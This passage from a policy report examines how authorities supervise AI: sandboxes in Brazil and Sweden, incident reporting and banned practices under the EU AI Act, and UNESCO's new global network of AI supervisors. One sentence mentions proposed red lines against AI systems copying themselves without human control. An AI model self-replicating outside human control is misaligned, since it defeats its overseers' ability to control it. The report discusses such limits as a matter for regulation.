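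Anjos concludes that Brazil's experience supports investing in this kind of learning. That seems premature for AI, because the ANPD issued its call for participants only in June 2025 and was still accepting applications that August. (He writes as an academic and does not speak for the ANPD.)

Lorrayne Porciuncula of the Datasphere Initiative cites an international count of 66 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology in January 2025. The count reflects how popular sandboxes have become but does not measure how well they work. Porciuncula warns that the public may see them as cover for harmful products, and that companies may expect lenient treatment. She recommends involving civil society groups from the planning stage and publishing a final report.

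The most practical evidence comes from Sweden, where Burden and his colleague Susanne Stenberg ran two "policy labs" in which authorities, companies and researchers worked out how existing rules apply to ships that use AI. In the first, from March 2021 to June 2022, the Swedish Transport Agency met monthly with the other partners. The group concluded that ferries with AI-assisted docking should have a safety case, a documented argument that the ship is safe, in addition to ordinary certification. It also found that the national rules for the agency's market surveillance did not cover boats under five metres without passengers.

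The second lab tested a ferry in Stockholm, the *MF Estelle*, which had gained its certificate on this basis. One trial compared wireless with wired transmission of steering instructions. Some information was lost, but the signals repeated enough of it that the loss was not critical. In the next trial, the team operated the ferry remotely from Trondheim, Norway.

The Transport Agency was not a partner in this second lab, mainly because it had no staff available. Instead, the team invited officials to demonstrations and told the agency about its plans early, so that the agency could prepare for its first notification of such a trial. If a national agency in a rich country struggles to staff a second project, smaller authorities will probably find it even harder. Burden and Stenberg advise starting small, using equipment companies already have, and buying technical infrastructure only for a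 concrete need.

The labs produced usable guidance, which the partners published. But the agency took part to learn and advise, and never had to use its supervisory powers. The Swedish experience therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a company and its supervisor disagree.

### Incident reports and red lines

For systems already in use, Zoumpalova proposes collecting reports of harm and enforcing bans on the most dangerous practices, which she calls "red lines".

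She describes four levels of danger. A hazard is a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone, and an incident causes limited harm. An emergency moves too fast for normal procedures, while a crisis spreads across borders and harms many people. Supervisors should try to act while the danger is still a hazard or an incident. In one of UNESCO's training cases, a system can make very realistic deepfakes, which is a hazard. This becomes an incident when a fake video shows a public figure announcing a stock market crash and investors sell in panic.

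The supervisor needs to hear about such events quickly. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of infrastructure. For the systems in Annex III, this duty will probably begin only in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules.

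A general tool for making videos is probably not a high-risk system, so the provider in the deepfake case would not have to report the panic under Article 73. To fill this gap, Zoumpalova proposes giving employees, users, civil society groups and others secure ways to report. In another training case, former engineers reveal that their company rushed the testing of a medical system, which an authority might never have learned from the provider. Zoumpalova also suggests advertising the public's right to complain to market surveillance authorities as widely as airports and stations advertise compensation for delays.

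A reporting channel is fairly easy to set up, but someone has to read the reports, and Zoumpalova does not estimate how much work that would be. The public AI Incident Database has more than 900 cases, which suggests that collecting reports is possible, although Zandermann notes that its categories are unclear and its reports often incomplete.

Some of the red lines limit what people may do with AI, and Article 5 of the AI Act already bans several such uses. Others would limit how AI systems may behave, for example by forbidding them to copy themselves without human control. AI scientists called for limits of this kind at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, but no EU supervisor can yet enforce a general ban on such behaviour.

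To enforce Article 5, a supervisor inspects documents, audits the system and decides whether it falls under the ban. If it does, the authority can order the provider to correct or withdraw it. (Zoumpalova cites Article 20 for this power, but that article sets out the provider's own duties. The authority's power is in Article 79.)

She illustrates the difficulty with two more training cases. In the first, a bank wants to scan people in public space 50 metres before they enter a branch. In the second, software watches students during online exams and flags suspicious behaviour, such as looking down. The software falls under the ban on emotion recognition in education if it infers emotions such as anxiety, but if it only follows head movements, it is probably a high-risk system, which is legal under certain conditions. The supervisor would have to test the software to find out which it does.

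The bank, which Zoumpalova presents as the clearer case, is less clear than it looks because the ban on identifying people remotely in real time applies to law enforcement, not to banks. Even a firm prohibition leaves the authority with legal and technical work. It would probably have to show that the bank had built its database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras, or else use data protection law.

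Her evidence for the two methods together is mostly analogy. She points to the International Health Regulations, under which states must report disease outbreaks within 24 hours, and suggests shared incident data and joint crisis exercises for AI. All her examples of supervisors at work are invented training cases, so they show how the rules might apply but not how well the methods work.

### Coordination between regulators

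When a bank scans people's faces, the matter concerns both the data protection authority and the AI supervisor, and perhaps the financial regulator. Antunes, of the Portuguese National Cybersecurity Centre, believes that public administrations handle such overlaps badly. He thinks they divide each new technology into specialities and argue about who is responsible before agreeing on what needs to be done.

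Antunes proposes a coordinating body that regularly brings together everyone who deals with a technology. Its main tool would be a "regulatory card", a file that records an AI system's testing, release, updates, failures and inspections. A small authority could then use what other regulators had already learned about a system. For this to work, every regulator would have to add its records. Some of these would contain trade secrets, and Antunes does not explain who could read the card.

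The card is only a design so far. Coordinating bodies are more familiar, and Antunes says the Dutch and Cypriot arrangements for the AI Act follow a similar logic. He also describes his own centre's cybersecurity work, which includes seven regional centres that help organisations, a training academy and networks for sharing information. He believes this experience shows that coordination works, but he does not compare results before and after these institutions existed. His advice to begin without waiting for new laws has better support, since the European Working Group began without them.

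Rotenberg focuses mainly on cooperation between countries. He wants authorities to exchange incident reports, test methods, decisions and market observations. They would also keep a map of who supervises what in each country, answer a yearly survey, write non-binding guides to good practice and meet every year. UNESCO's new global network of supervisors could organise much of this.

Cooperation of the kind Rotenberg proposes has a long history in other fields. The regulators of an international bank's home and host countries meet in "supervisory colleges" to share information and assess the bank together. Authorities could do something similar for an AI model that companies in many countries use. Consumer protection agencies jointly sweep websites for unfair practices, and data protection authorities have worked together for years. These precedents make cooperation one of the better-tested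 proposals in the report. But some of the strongest examples, such as cooperation between the EU's data protection authorities, are based on law, and a voluntary network cannot force its members to share information.

Rotenberg sees cooperation as a way for authorities with few technical staff to draw on the expertise of others. If one country finds that a credit-scoring system puts certain groups at a disadvantage, others can check similar systems before anyone complains. He accepts that investigations and trade secrets must stay confidential, and suggests sharing anonymised summaries instead. A small authority could use a summary to decide what to investigate, but to act against the provider it would still have to obtain the data itself and find someone able to analyse it.

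## The global network of AI supervisors

In June 2025, UNESCO launched the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS), which could organise some of the cooperation Rotenberg has in mind. The network includes public authorities from inside and outside the EU, some of them from countries with no law similar to the AI Act.

### From an EU project to a worldwide network

From the start, UNESCO had intended the project's lessons for countries outside Europe as well. A government whose readiness assessment showed it had nobody to supervise AI could use much of the material UNESCO was preparing for European officials.

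The project had been running for about 18 months when UNESCO and Thailand held the third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok, from 24 to 27 June 2025. More than 1,200 people from 88 countries took part, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. On the first day, the new network held a closed session about its mission, the benefits of membership and how members would work together. Existing members also discussed their priorities, so some authorities had evidently joined before the public launch. Luxembourg's data protection commission, CNPD, sent the head of its AI department, Sadia Berdaï. Azoulay announced the network on 25 June, and CNPD gives 26 June as the official launch date.

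UNESCO launched a separate network in Bangkok for civil society and academia. Supervisors can probably speak more openly about unfinished cases and their own weaknesses without campaigners and researchers present. But people outside government are often the first to notice when an AI system causes harm, and it is unclear how their reports would reach GNAIS.

The supervisors held their first network meeting at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, almost certainly on Monday 29 September 2025. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, they reviewed the terms of reference, the membership and proposed work plans. They also reviewed the network's training materials and compared ways of building expertise. The RDI, the Dutch authority that had asked the Commission for help two years earlier, presented a proposal for dividing the members into subgroups.

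The second expert roundtable took place in the same building, apparently the next day. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which joined the network in Paris that autumn, attended both meetings. According to Okaz, SDAIA's head of AI governance, Raneem Al-Qattan, told the roundtable about Saudi work on auditing algorithms and assessing the impact of AI. Participants also discussed open-source models, which developers anywhere can download and adapt. Supervisors want contacts abroad partly because the developer of such a model, the company that adapts it and the people it affects may all be in different countries.

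### Members and leadership

CNPD describes the members as public authorities responsible for supervising AI systems. They include bodies as different as a data protection commission and a national agency for data and AI. SDAIA's admission suggests that a country can take part without an equivalent of the AI Act.

There seems to be no published list or count of the network's members. Only CNPD and SDAIA can be named with confidence, although the RDI's role at the first meeting suggests that it is also a member. The 88 countries at the Bangkok forum sent ministers, researchers and others as well as supervisors, so that figure is a poor guide to the network's size.

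In January 2026, CNPD announced that it had been elected co-chair alongside SDAIA, so one chair comes from the EU and the other from outside it. This may help members outside the EU to see GNAIS as more than an extension of EU policy, though CNPD did not give that as a reason. CNPD also did not explain how the vote worked, how long the chairs serve or what they can decide.

CNPD probably took on this role before it had its full powers in Luxembourg, since the country had still not settled its arrangements for the AI Act two months later.

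### What members can do together

The network's stated aims are to strengthen supervisory institutions, promote cooperation between countries, and help members exchange practices, tools and specialised training. Okaz reports that members also get access to a collection of case studies and good practices, and that the network is meant to develop common tools and standards.

An authority that has never examined a benefits algorithm could train its staff with UNESCO's case study of one. It could then ask a more experienced member of the network which documents to request and which groups of claimants to compare. But it would need powers under national law to make the employment agency hand them over.

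GNAIS has no publicly described role in joint investigations, binding decisions or the exchange of case files. Case files may include a company's technical documents, the results of unfinished tests and the names of people who complained, so they are much more sensitive than case studies written for training.

EU members could not freely share such files even if GNAIS provided for it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information. They may exchange it with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only under a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. Nothing published about GNAIS suggests that joining it creates such an arrangement. Within the EU, Article 74 allows national authorities and the Commission to propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in two or more member states. An authority in Luxembourg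 could therefore propose a joint investigation with France, but GNAIS gives it no legal route to one with Saudi Arabia.

Members could still share anonymised findings, as Rotenberg suggests, but their effect would depend on each country's law. For example, CNPD might find that a recruitment system rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones, and an authority in another country might repeat the test with the same result. If that country's law does not prohibit the practice, the company might fix the system only in Luxembourg.

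The network's collection of case studies could become more useful if members added their real decisions, because teaching cases usually stop before anyone knows whether the authority's response worked. In UNESCO's report on the first roundtable, Zandermann says OBSERVE could grow into a global architecture for AI governance, and the network's collection could serve as a shared version of his evidence library. Few members will have many closed AI cases to contribute yet, though.

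### The Riyadh forum

UNESCO held its fourth Global Forum with SDAIA and the International Centre for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. According to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the forum took place alongside Saudi Arabia's Global AI Summit, and the EU has co-funded the series since 2024. Before the event, Akhbaar24's *194 دولة تترقب مخرجات منتدى أخلاقيات الذكاء بالرياض* reported that the organisers planned about 30 sessions and workshops with more than 100 speakers.

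GNAIS held a panel on 16 September, but there seems to be no published record of what the panellists said. It is also unclear whether the members have adopted the work plans and subgroups they discussed in Paris. Apart from the election and the panel, there is little public evidence of the network's activity in 2026. Members may well be doing useful work in private, but outsiders cannot judge it.

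In the hosts' opening speeches, Regner called for countries to take part in AI governance on an equitable basis. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said countries should start from common principles and adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures, Xinhua reported. GNAIS works in much the same way. Its members use the Recommendation as a common reference, and each applies its own law.

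Countries with different courts, languages and public services can reasonably adapt the Recommendation's principles, but a government could also use adaptation to avoid a principle altogether. For example, the Recommendation rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance, and a state that wanted such a system could describe it as a national security priority. GNAIS has no known procedure for objecting to this.

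### Different laws and degrees of independence

Members that agree an AI system is unfair may have very different powers to deal with it. An EU authority with full powers under the AI Act can order a correction if the system breaches a duty already in force. SDAIA oversees Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, so it has binding rules to apply when an AI system uses personal data. For AI more generally, the country has adopted seven ethical principles, which Al-Eqtisadiah's *منتدى أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي يبحث حوكمة القطاع من الرياض* (2026) lists as fairness, security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. They resemble the Recommendation's principles and, like them, carry no fines of their own.

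The gap will widen in December 2027, when most of the EU's high-risk rules start to apply. Until then, a European supervisor and a Saudi one may both have to rely on data protection law when they examine the same recruitment system.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires competent authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. EU data protection law goes further and requires authorities such as CNPD to act with complete independence. SDAIA, by contrast, is close to the centre of government. According to Okaz, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, chairs its board.

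SDAIA also promotes AI. In Bangkok, it presented its experience in building a national AI ecosystem (Al Riyadh Daily, *Saudi Arabia Showcases Its Experience in Building AI Ecosystem*). At the Riyadh forum, Alghamdi said that more than 40 academic programmes had been launched since the start of the year. SDAIA also manages the national data portfolio, according to Arab News' *Saudi AI authority to boost global data protection efforts* (2026).

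Combining these roles has some advantages. An agency that works with data and AI every day is likely to employ people who understand them, and many supervisors struggle to hire such people. But if a Saudi ministry used an AI system that wrongly cut off people's benefits, SDAIA would have to investigate a government led by its own chairman. Even if it investigated thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the people affected would have little reason to trust the result.

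Some European authorities also have close ties to government. The RDI is part of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, which also wants Dutch technology companies to grow. It still differs greatly from an authority chaired by a prime minister, because EU law requires it to be impartial when it enforces the AI Act. But a rule that excluded every authority with ties to a ministry would also exclude some of the European ones.

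GNAIS itself seems to have drawn little published criticism, perhaps because little about its work is public. One concern is that governments can gain prestige by joining before showing that they supervise any AI. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities* described the accession as a milestone that strengthened the kingdom's international position in AI. Another concern is that members might avoid awkward subjects, such as AI in policing, so that they can all agree on guidance.

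### The case for a wide membership

Even so, GNAIS has good reasons to admit many countries. Companies sell the same AI systems across borders, and a faulty one can harm people whether or not their country has an AI law. If GNAIS admitted only authorities that enforce such a law, most of its members would probably come from the EU, where the European Working Group and the European AI Board already exist.

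Officials elsewhere can use the training now, under laws on data protection, consumer rights or medical devices. Before their parliament writes an AI law, they may also learn which powers they lack. GNAIS apparently makes no binding decisions, so a member that protects its own government cannot use the network to stop an investigation in another country.

These arguments are strongest for sharing training and testing methods, which stay almost as useful when a member with weak independence also has them. They are much weaker for sharing confidential evidence, because an authority might reasonably hesitate to give a dissident's complaint or a company's source code to an agency close to another government. If GNAIS ever starts sharing such evidence, a smaller group with stricter conditions would make more sense than the whole membership.

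The network could make the differences between its members easier to see without excluding anyone. Each member could publish which laws it enforces, who appoints its leaders, whether it also develops or promotes AI, and whether it can investigate other public bodies. Members would then know how much weight to give each other's findings.

### A more ambitious Dutch proposal

In 2024, before GNAIS existed, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), argued for a stronger form of cooperation. Its *Supervisory Perspective on Global AI Governance*, a response to the interim report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, called for a global AI institution that would help countries monitor risks, set standards, exchange knowledge and review each other's work. The AP drew on its experience of coordinating AI supervision in the Netherlands since 2023 and reporting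 twice a year on the risks AI poses to fundamental rights and public values.

GNAIS covers the exchange of knowledge, and its plans for common tools and standards overlap with the AP's second function. Its published aims do not include risk monitoring or peer review. Risk monitoring would be a fairly natural extension, since members could send short reports on the problems they see and the network could combine them into a regular overview, much as the AP does nationally.

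Peer review would be more uncomfortable, but it would test members' independence directly. A team from several authorities would examine how another member works, including whether it has enough staff and whether it has ever ruled against its own government. Countries already assess one another this way in the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. GNAIS could begin with volunteers, and its two co-chairs would be obvious candidates to go first.
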